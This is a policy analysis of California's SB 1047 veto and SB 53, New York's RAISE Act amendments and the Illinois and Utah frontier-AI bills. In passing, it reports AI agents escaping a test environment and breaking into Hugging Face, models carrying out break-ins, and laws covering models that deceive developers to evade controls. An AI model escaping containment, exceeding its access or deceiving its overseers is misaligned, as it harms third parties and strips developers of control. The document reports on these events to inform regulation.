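In a post quoted by Legal Dive, Wiener wrote on the day of the veto that it left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". The bill's co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, promised to keep working on legislation in their statement *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), Newsom announced that he had recruited experts to advise the state on guardrails. This gave Wiener his first way to find out what kind of bill the governor might sign.

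## How did the same senator get SB 53 signed a year later?

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model, and it creates no new liability when a model causes harm. Wiener dropped the parts of SB 1047 that developers feared most and based the rest on a report that Newsom had commissioned.

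The sponsor and the governor were the same both times, and the Senate voted almost the same way. Its last vote on SB 1047 was 30–9, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records its last vote on SB 53 as 29–8. In the Assembly, the noes fell from 16 to seven. The San Francisco Public Press gives the Assembly vote on SB 53 as 57–7, while FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 ayes, perhaps because Assembly members can add their votes after a roll call. Both bills passed easily, so the legislative votes don't explain the different outcomes. The obvious explanation is the change in the text, but Newsom's role was also different. He set no public terms for signing SB 1047, whereas his office took part in the talks on SB 53.

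### The governor's working group

In his veto message, Newsom complained that SB 1047 lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about what AI systems could do and how quickly they were improving. He asked three people to lead a group that would supply this evidence. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and prominent opponent of SB 1047, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The others were Jennifer Tour Chayes, who ran Berkeley's computing college, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models circulated a draft in March 2025 and published its final report on 17 June.

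*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill, but it rejected the idea that lawmakers should act only on harms that have already happened. Medicine can often wait for randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is much less mature, so the report also counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence.

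Bommasani and colleagues summed up their approach as "trust but verify". They recommended that developers publish how they manage risks and what their pre-release tests find. They said the law should protect whistleblowers, and outside researchers who might otherwise be sued for testing models. They also recommended a reporting system to collect cases of harm after release. They called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advised the state to include ways to change them. This weakened Newsom's earlier objection to regulating models by size, although the group endorsed no particular threshold.

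The group also had evidence that didn't exist when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. TIME reports two of its examples: OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on one test, and Anthropic had said its Claude 4 models might be able to help terrorists make biological weapons.

Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says the report's recommendations mostly mirror the policies Newsom had just vetoed, but without serious discussion of legal liability. This slightly overstates the similarity, since none of the report's eight principles calls for a limit on releasing models either. The omissions helped Wiener by suggesting which parts of SB 1047 he could revive with the support of the governor's own experts.

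### How Wiener rebuilt the bill

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, months before the group finished. The bill then dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups that SB 1047 had also included. The Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May, so it was already halfway through the legislature when the report came out. In July, while the bill was in the Assembly, Wiener added the controversial parts, the duties on frontier developers, so most senators didn't vote on them until the final weekend of the session.

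Encode and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 53, as they had SB 1047. The Secure AI Project, a non-profit, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third co-sponsor. In a letter reproduced by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the Secure AI Project and its allies matched each main provision to a passage in the working group's report, so Newsom would have been criticising his own experts if he had called the bill unscientific. For example, SB 53 followed the report's recommendation to combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.

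The Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then made the bill stronger (Bennett, 2025, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*). It added yearly outside audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The audits would start in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Developers would also have to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, though SB 53 never required them to have that ability. To protect start-ups, the committee limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

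| Feature | Wiener's text, 8 July | After the privacy committee, July | Law signed in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Over 10^26 operations | Also over $100 million in revenue | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Duty or limit on release | Publish and implement a protocol; no limit on release | Same, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Publish and follow a framework; no limit on release |
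| Audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Same, but fewer incidents count |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### What the bill lost before signature

The Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill on 29 August without the audits and with the revenue threshold raised to $500 million. A second round of cuts followed on 5 September. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) lists the changes and describes the result as "very light-touch". The San Francisco Public Press reckoned that the main duties now applied to only five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

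Some of the most important cuts were in the definitions. The July text required a developer to report any theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. The final text requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. The developer would not have to tell the state about such a theft until someone was hurt. The July text also required a report if loss of control over a model damaged property, but the final text again requires death or injury.

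Wiener narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk in a similar way. In July it included a model's ability to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The signed law covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which excludes most help it might give a human hacker. The September text also broadened the definition by lowering the threshold for deaths and serious injuries from more than 100 people to more than 50, after Bauer-Kahan questioned the higher number at a hearing.

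The attorney general also lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer. The state's technology department will instead recommend changes each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The working group had wanted thresholds that could keep up with the technology, and Newsom had called for the same in his veto message. On this point he signed a less flexible law than the one he had rejected, because SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the compute threshold.

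Nobody has fully explained these edits. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that they came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Four days after the bill passed, Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff declined to say who had asked for which changes.

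Four main parts of the bill survived.

- Published frameworks. A large developer must explain how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, how it protects its weights and how it manages the dangers of using its own models internally. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.
- Incident reports. These go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also receives confidential summaries of internal-use risks, normally every three months.
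- Whistleblower protection. Developers can't punish employees in risk-related jobs for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Contractors had this protection in July but lost it.
- CalCompute. A 14-member consortium must design the cluster by January 2027, but only if the legislature provides the money.

### Which companies took which side

SB 53 drew much less opposition than SB 1047 had in 2024. The San Francisco Public Press counts 165 companies and organisations that registered against SB 1047. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed eight opponents of SB 53 on 9 September, all of them business associations. The counts may use different methods, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

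The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, opposed the bill in both July and September. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Committee staff warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest cuts to the bill, so the September position lists may overstate the opposition.

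Anthropic gave Wiener's office technical help and, after the bill's audit requirement was removed, endorsed it by 11 September. No other large developer publicly supported the bill, and Google took no public position. On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law doesn't do this, but it takes a small step in that direction by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules that meet certain conditions. Meta launched its own super PAC in August to resist state regulation. According to Transformer, companies made most of their complaints about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws privately, in Wiener's office.

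### Was a weaker law the price of any law?

There is a fairly strong case that Newsom signed SB 53 because it was weaker than the bill he had vetoed. The vetoed bill included audits, a limit on release and exposure to damages, and SB 53 had none of these. His office was also involved when the text changed. The July version had passed the Assembly's judiciary committee 12–0 and its privacy committee 10–0, so Wiener didn't need the later cuts to win over those members. He more likely made them to get the bill out of Appropriations, which could have quietly held it, or to get it signed.

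But it is hard to show that every cut was necessary. The July version already had no limit on release and no new liability, the parts of SB 1047 that developers had found hardest to accept. An audit duty starting in 2030 would have required little of developers for years, and Newsom's experts had recommended third-party evaluation. Illinois enacted an audit duty in July 2026, although far fewer AI companies are based there. Giving up liability was probably necessary to get the bill signed, but there is much weaker evidence that cutting the audits and the $10 million penalty was necessary.

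Other critics thought the law mostly required companies to do what they already did. Transformer points out that most of them already published safety policies and test results, though inconsistently, and that nearly all except Meta had signed the European code. Wiener's own press release, *What They Are Saying*, similarly describes SB 53 as codifying the companies' voluntary commitments to "establish a level playing field".

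Writing companies' safety promises into law still adds obligations. A company that weakens its framework now has to explain the change publicly, and it breaks the law if it ignores what it has published. The European code requires safety frameworks too, but companies don't have to publish them in full. SB 53 also makes developers report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener calls that reporting requirement a world first.

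The $1 million penalty is small, at 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that only just reaches the $500 million revenue threshold. It punishes a breach of the law's disclosure and reporting duties, and victims of a disaster could still sue under ordinary law. The San Francisco Public Press's calculation that the fine amounts to $20,000 a life in a disaster that kills 50 people is therefore misleading.

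A bigger weakness is that the state may never learn of a violation. No auditor checks whether a company follows its framework, and the state has no right to read what the company redacts. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on insiders reporting violations, and the final text protects fewer of them than the July version.

### Why verification came back without a duty to use it

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. That September, Newsom signed two laws on the outside checks that had been cut from it. SB 813, sponsored by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods. Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had added the audits to SB 53, sponsored AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. *Key Institutional Considerations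 for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* explains that the designations are due by 2028 and auditors must register by 2029, but no developer has to hire one.

Starting with a register of auditors had practical and political advantages. In 2025, the privacy committee had delayed the audit duty because there were too few auditors, and a duty to hire them would be hard to enforce until the state could say who was qualified. A register also costs developers nothing, so they had little reason to oppose it. Neither explanation comes from the sponsors, so how much each mattered is a guess.

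The drawback is that the developer decides whether to have an evaluation, chooses and pays the evaluator, and can limit what the evaluator sees. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluation non-profit METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies would keep working with them. That month State Senator Josh Becker proposed a law that would make verification compulsory. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* reports that his Frontier AI Safety Act would also make major developers devote a set percentage of their research to safety and publish the figures. That requirement would need a tight definition of safety research, because companies could otherwise meet it by relabelling work they already do.

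### What had changed since the veto

By then Newsom was moving back towards the bill he had vetoed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. These incidents exposed the gap left by the September 2025 edits. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says that SB 53 required reports only of incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. That slightly understates what the law covered, because its clause on deceptive models might have applied to some of the behaviour. But the July 2025 wording on property damage would have given the state much clearer grounds to require a report.

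On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law within two months, including outside evaluators and a "kill switch". Both ideas had been in SB 1047. Wiener praised the order and said he was glad that his 2024 framework was still guiding policy.

Newsom presented the results in an 85-page report in Washington on 18 November. Four outside experts had advised the agencies, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who had reviewed the 2025 working group's draft. The table compares the law Newsom had signed with the main proposals, as given in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

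| Subject | SB 53 as signed | Recommendation, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developers write their own | The state sets a minimum |
| Outside checks | Optional | Compulsory, by licensed bodies, from training to deployment |
| Critical incidents | 15 days | 48 hours, with more kinds of incident included |
| Whistleblowers | Employees in risk-related jobs | Contractors and former employees too |
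| Shutdown | No requirement | Developers must show that they can do it, and the state can order it |
| AI that designs AI | Summaries of internal-use risks | The state can cap it, and developers disclose the computing power they use for it |

The shutdown power goes further than SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut down their models but did not let officials order a shutdown without going to court. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed.

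Public alarm about AI had grown, and several industry leaders had endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower development. Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, so a verification requirement looked less radical. Newsom also had political reasons to act. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes him as a likely presidential candidate with a "mixed record" on AI regulation, and the plan let him attack President Trump for leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. In 2024, his presidential ambitions had seemed a reason to veto Wiener's bill.

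SB 53 is therefore weaker evidence that Newsom would accept only a weak law. He rejected strong duties in 2024 but recommended some even stronger ones in 2026, after incidents had made the risk easier to see and the companies had become less opposed. The working group's report probably helped in 2025 by giving him a respectable way to sign a bill from the senator whose previous bill he had rejected.

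Recommending a law is also easier than signing one, because the proposals have no force until the legislature acts, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January 2027. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions chosen by Newsom's office, includes Becerra's promise to move quickly on standards, verification, incident reports and shutdown powers. It also includes praise from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who was encouraged that the report left the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. Cuéllar, who had co-led the 2025 working group, spoke for Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer and welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, but Wiener was leaving for Congress, so someone else would have to sponsor them.

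## How did New York's RAISE Act change after the legislature had passed it?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed both houses of the state legislature on 12 June 2025. That version barred large AI developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, on condition that legislators replace almost all of it with language from California's SB 53. Her first proposal nearly copied the California law. The sponsors refused it and got a shorter reporting deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and a new state office that can write rules, but they did not get the release ban back.

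### The two sponsors

Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, is a computer scientist with a master's degree in machine learning. He spent several years at Palantir, a data-analysis company, and then worked at start-ups, including one that used AI to help banks catch money launderers, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He said the bill was a response to the voluntary safety promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023. In his view, the companies had broken the spirit of those promises by skimping on safety checks and releasing models without publishing safety documents.

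Bores also tried to address technical objections before he introduced the bill. He told Transformer that he sent the leading AI companies a draft in the autumn of 2024 and a second one that December. Some replied with detailed comments. He complained that those who sent none, particularly Californian venture capital firms, later became some of the loudest groups paying to defeat the bill.

Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in the Senate on 27 March 2025. He had already beaten a well-funded technology lobby once, when he passed a law to protect children on social media. One poll found that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, and the San Francisco Public Press (2026) counted 79 letters to legislators, 73 of them in favour.

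### How a chapter amendment works

A chapter amendment is a second bill that rewrites a law the governor has just agreed to sign. MultiState described the procedure in June 2025, shortly before the RAISE Act went through it.

1. The legislature passes the bill, usually in June as its session ends, and then holds on to it. If the Senate passed it first, as happened here, the sponsor can have it held back. By custom, legislators wait until the governor asks for it.
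2. The governor asks for the bill. She then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, or 30 days if the legislature is out of session. Hochul called for the RAISE Act in the second week of December.
3. Her staff send the sponsors a marked-up text, known as a redline, and the two sides bargain in private.
4. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill exactly as it passed and issues a memo describing the promised changes.
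5. When the next session opens, the sponsors introduce a second bill containing those changes. Both houses pass it and the governor signs it too. Nothing in law obliges legislators to keep their side of the deal, but MultiState notes that none have dared to break one.

New York governors once used chapter amendments mainly to fix drafting errors. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) found that Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills that reached her, twice the rate of her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo. She had vetoed about one in eight.

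The gap between passage and signature helps lobbyists because a group that failed to persuade a majority of 213 legislators in public can try again with one governor in private. Hochul's office has also asked legislators to send it sensitive bills in December, when the holidays distract the press and public. In 2023, for example, a real-estate lobby objected to a bill that would have listed the owners of limited liability companies in a public database. Bragg and Mellins report that Hochul's office got the database restricted to law enforcement and regulators. The sponsor, Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal, accepted this as better than a veto, but the campaign group Reinvent Albany said it would have preferred a veto, because the public would then have known what had happened.

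Hochul says in her defence that legislators pass about 500 bills in little more than a week, which leaves no time for talks beforehand. That complaint is fair for many bills but weak for the RAISE Act, which had been public since March.

### Six months of lobbying

The American Innovators Network, a lobby group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, ran the most visible campaign. Transformer found that the network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York in 2025. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills, and Google showed its advertisements about the act more than six million times. Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, also asked for a veto. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) shows that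 NetChoice and the American Innovators Network were still pressing Hochul in November to reject the bill.

Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology companies, wanted the state to follow California. Its president, Julie Samuels, argued that similar rules in two large states would amount to a national standard, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*.

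Both sides also raised money for Hochul's 2026 re-election campaign. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in October that brought in nearly $250,000. The San Francisco Public Press, citing The New York Times, reports that Hochul raised money in San Francisco with help from Samuels and Ron Conway, an investor who backed Leading the Future, a super PAC opposed to the bill. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Because both sides raised money for her, donations alone can't explain why she took one side.

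Fear of the super PAC is a more plausible influence, though the evidence is thin. Leading the Future began advertising against Bores's campaign for Congress in the same week that Hochul produced her redline. In *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, Lapowsky quotes an anonymous source who had read the redline and said the super PAC had "scared" Hochul, but called this a gut reaction.

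### Four versions of the text

| Feature | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Hochul's redline, December 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, and smaller models derived from them | Same, but derived models only above $5 million | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as the redline |
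| Duty or limit on release | Publish and implement a safety protocol; no release at unreasonable risk | Same | Publish and follow a framework; no limit on release | Same as the redline, but the framework must be "in detail" |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor | None | None | None |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, and fewer incidents count | 72 hours, or 24 for an imminent threat to life; fewer incidents count |
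| Maximum penalty | 5% of computing cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office that can fine developers for not registering |

The sponsors had made large concessions before Hochul got involved. As introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a yearly outside audit, protected employees and contractors who reported a danger, and required a company planning its first very large model to publish a safety protocol before training began. Legislators had removed all three provisions by June. They had also made it harder to hold a developer responsible for what someone else did with its model. The March version required only that the developer's conduct had made the harm substantially easier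 or more likely. By June, that conduct had to be a substantial factor in a foreseeable harm that better design or security could reasonably have prevented.

Hochul's proposed edits crossed out all the remaining text of the bill. Lapowsky's sources described them as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. City & State's sources thought a veto was likely if she meant it, because legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law.

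Lapowsky's anonymous sources, who disliked the redline, also claimed that it went further than Tech:NYC had asked. They said the group had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that the governor had ignored those preferences. Tech:NYC declined to comment. The group could have held these preferences even though Samuels had publicly asked for a law like California's, since a group can want uniform rules overall and still prefer New York's wording on a few points. If the claim is true, Hochul was not simply passing on the local industry's demands.

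The redline removed the release ban, and the final law did not restore it. The ban had covered a company's own use of a model as well as public release, with exceptions for training and testing. The final law still requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a developer can break the law by releasing a dangerous model if its framework forbids this. A developer that commits to less in its framework therefore faces fewer restrictions.

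The change in coverage is harder to judge than critics suggested. The June bill applied to any developer that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, even if it had no revenue. Transformer gives Ilya Sutskever's start-up, Safe Superintelligence, as a likely example. Under the final law, a company like this must publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The attorney general also can't fine it under the act, because the penalty clause applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

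The June bill covered a model only if its final training run cost more than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations could cost less than that, and the bill would not have covered it even if a very rich company had built it. The final law has no cost test. It also counts the computing used for fine-tuning and other training after the original run, which the June cost test left out.

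The redline also removed a clause on distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The sponsors had aimed the clause at companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models this way, and one of Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul had "let China off the hook". The removal may matter less than that implies, because the June text imposed duties only on developers that had also spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A company that distilled its models cheaply might have been exempt anyway.

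### The 72-hour deadline and what it applies to

The sponsors' best-known gain was the reporting deadline. Under the New York State Senate's June text, a developer had 72 hours to report a "safety incident" to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe one had happened. The final law keeps both the deadline and the "reasonable belief" test, but developers report to the new office instead.

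But the list of incidents changed completely. The June list included a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of a model's weights, the failure of critical controls, and unauthorised use. Any of these counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The New York State Senate's amendment replaces these with SB 53's list of "critical safety incidents". Three of its four categories require actual harm, and the fourth is the clause on models that deceive their developers.

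If thieves copied a model's weights on a Monday and this clearly raised the risk of an attack, the June text would have required the developer to report the theft by Thursday. The final law requires no report until the theft leads to death or injury. Gounardes gave up the June clause in the negotiations, though his communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the senator had written it to close this same loophole in California's law.

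The newspaper calls the result post-disaster documentation, which is right about most incidents but slightly too harsh, because the deception category doesn't require victims. When lives are in immediate danger, both states require a report within 24 hours, so New York's shorter deadline matters mainly in other cases, where California allows 15 days.

### The maximum penalty, worked through

Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in revenue fails to publish a required safety document, pays the maximum fine, and later does the same thing again.

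| Text | First violation | Repeat violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million | $40 million |
| RAISE Act, final | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |

The final total of $4 million is a tenth of the June figure of $40 million and twice California's. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $40 million is 0.4 percent of revenue and $4 million is 0.04 percent. Neither fine would hurt the company much financially, though a lawsuit by the state might do more harm by damaging its reputation.

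The March version would have penalised the biggest companies far more heavily. It set the penalty at 5 percent of what the developer had spent on computing for its frontier models, and 15 percent for a repeat violation. A developer that had spent $200 million would have faced the same $10 million and $30 million penalties as in the June version, but one that had spent $2 billion would have faced $100 million and $300 million. The sponsors switched to fixed amounts before the bill passed, which favoured the companies that spent the most on computing.

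The June text also expressly let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, which could have stopped a release, but the final penalty clause provides only for fines.

### An office in the Department of Financial Services

The new office sits in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers, and large developers pay for it through fees. Neither SB 53 nor the June bill has an equivalent. The office receives incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, and from 2028 it must publish a yearly report. Large developers must register with it, renew every two years and disclose their main owners. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day the developer fails to register.

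The office's most important power is rulemaking. It can issue regulations to carry out the act, and it can consider extra reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. For instance, it could require developers to send it their frameworks directly or to provide more information after an incident. This lets New York update parts of the law without a vote, although the office probably can't use this power to bring back the release ban. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that when Hochul announced the hire in September 2026, she said the state could also require an AI "kill switch". That would probably need new legislation, because the rulemaking clause mentions only reporting and publication requirements as possible additions.

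By late November, the office had a name, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, and a working registration portal. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Letitia James, had also set up an AI enforcement unit. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). This may restore some of the outside checking lost with the audits, but the act doesn't require the centre's involvement, which was the governor's decision.

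### The delay to January 2027

The June text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. The amendment moved the date to 1 January 2027. This gave companies more time to prepare and the state more time to create a new office, but it left California as the only state enforcing such a law for most of 2026.

Legislators narrowly missed the 19 March deadline for replacing the June text before it took effect. Gounardes's communications director had told the San Francisco Public Press that missing that date would mean "not doing our jobs correctly". BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) lists the Assembly's vote on 11 March, delivery to the governor on 20 March and her signature on 27 March. Based on those dates, the original act, including its ban on unsafe releases, appears to have been in force for eight days.

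### How each side described the deal

On 19 December, the day Hochul signed the bill, the sponsors celebrated terms that were not yet in it. Their press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), listed the new office, the $3 million fine and the requirement for detailed safety plans as features of the new law. Hochul had signed the June text, and the release did not mention the agreement to rewrite it. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

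Gounardes was more guarded a month later. He told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt a lot of pressure from venture capitalists, and that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and would not see the sponsors' point of view. He was happy with the outcome but intended to push for more.

His claim to have the strongest law was reasonable in December 2025, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* points out that New York's act lacks California's whistleblower protections. The claim became harder to defend in July 2026, when Illinois enacted mandatory audits.

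Hochul presented the rewrite as a clarification. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval memo, in which she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and that she had secured "certain clarifications". Her criticism was fair for some of the June text, which told developers to use "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risk and left the courts to decide what those words meant. The final law lists ten subjects that a framework must address. But the need for clarity doesn't explain why she cut the fines by 90 percent or replaced a computing-cost test with a revenue test, because both original provisions were already specific.

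The industry mostly wanted matching rules, and largely got them. In its statement on the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". The San Francisco Public Press calculates that the provisions taken from SB 53 keep about 95 percent of its wording. That figure is a poor measure of legal effect, since the difference between 72 hours and 15 days is only a few words. Lawyers disagree about how much the remaining differences matter. Berman and Oberfield concluded that the law goes no further than SB 53 in substance, whereas Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some of the law's provisions a "marked departure" and treats it as another state standard.

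### What the sponsors gained by refusing the redline

The sponsors risked little by refusing the redline. SB 53 already bound the same large companies, so a copy of it would have added little except a second attorney general who could sue them. One of Lapowsky's sources saw almost no difference between signing the redline and vetoing the bill.

Hochul also had reasons to avoid a veto. She was seeking re-election, the bill was popular, and she had been saying in public that states must act because Washington would not. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December, during the talks, so a veto would have looked like giving in to him. A veto was still a real possibility, because she had twice proposed sweeping late changes to another measure, the Grieving Families Act, and vetoed it both times when legislators refused them.

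The office was probably the most valuable gain, because it can add requirements later and has staff to read what companies send. The 72-hour deadline is useful but applies to too few events, and the higher fine for repeat violations is still small. Requiring a framework to be detailed gives the attorney general a better argument against a company that publishes vague promises. Hochul conceded nothing on the release ban, the revenue threshold or the list of incidents, which together had made the June bill much stronger than California's.

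The sponsors might have had more leverage if they had passed the bill earlier in the year. Blair Horner, who runs the campaign organisation New York Public Interest Research Group, suggested doing this with the Grieving Families Act. If a bill reaches the governor in February, her ten days to sign or veto it begin while legislators are still in Albany and able to override a veto. The RAISE Act passed in the last days of the session. But when Bragg and Mellins wrote in 2024, Democrats had held enough seats to override Hochul for three successive sessions and had never done it, so she might not have taken the threat of an override seriously.

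## Why did an AI safety bill pass in Illinois and not in Utah?

Illinois enacted the country's third law on frontier AI models on 6 July 2026. Earlier that year, a Utah bill with much of the same wording had stalled on the floor of the state House. Both bills used SB 53 as a template, and both had sponsors from the majority party. The Illinois law is stricter in one important respect, because it requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The biggest difference was the opposition. Trade groups fought the Illinois audits with specific complaints, some of which legislators could address by amending the bill. But the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that his state's bill was "unfixable".

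### From announcement to signature

Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats from the suburbs north of Chicago, sponsored the Illinois bill, SB 315. Legislators announced it on 13 May 2026 in a package of eight AI bills, with less than three weeks of the session left. BillTrack50 dates the bill number to January 2025, so the sponsors seem to have put new text into an old bill.

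Another of Didech's bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, had already included the audits, along with provisions on chatbots and their risks to children. SB 315 kept the audits but left out the chatbot provisions. Scott Wisor helped shape SB 315 as policy director of the Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored SB 53. He testified that three leading developers had found in their own tests that their models could give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon.

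On 13 May the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor. The sponsors amended the bill the following week. According to NPR Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency had requested the changes. The amendment set out who could carry out an audit and what it should contain, protected companies' confidential information, and moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028. It also required large developers to file ownership details and pay fees to the state.

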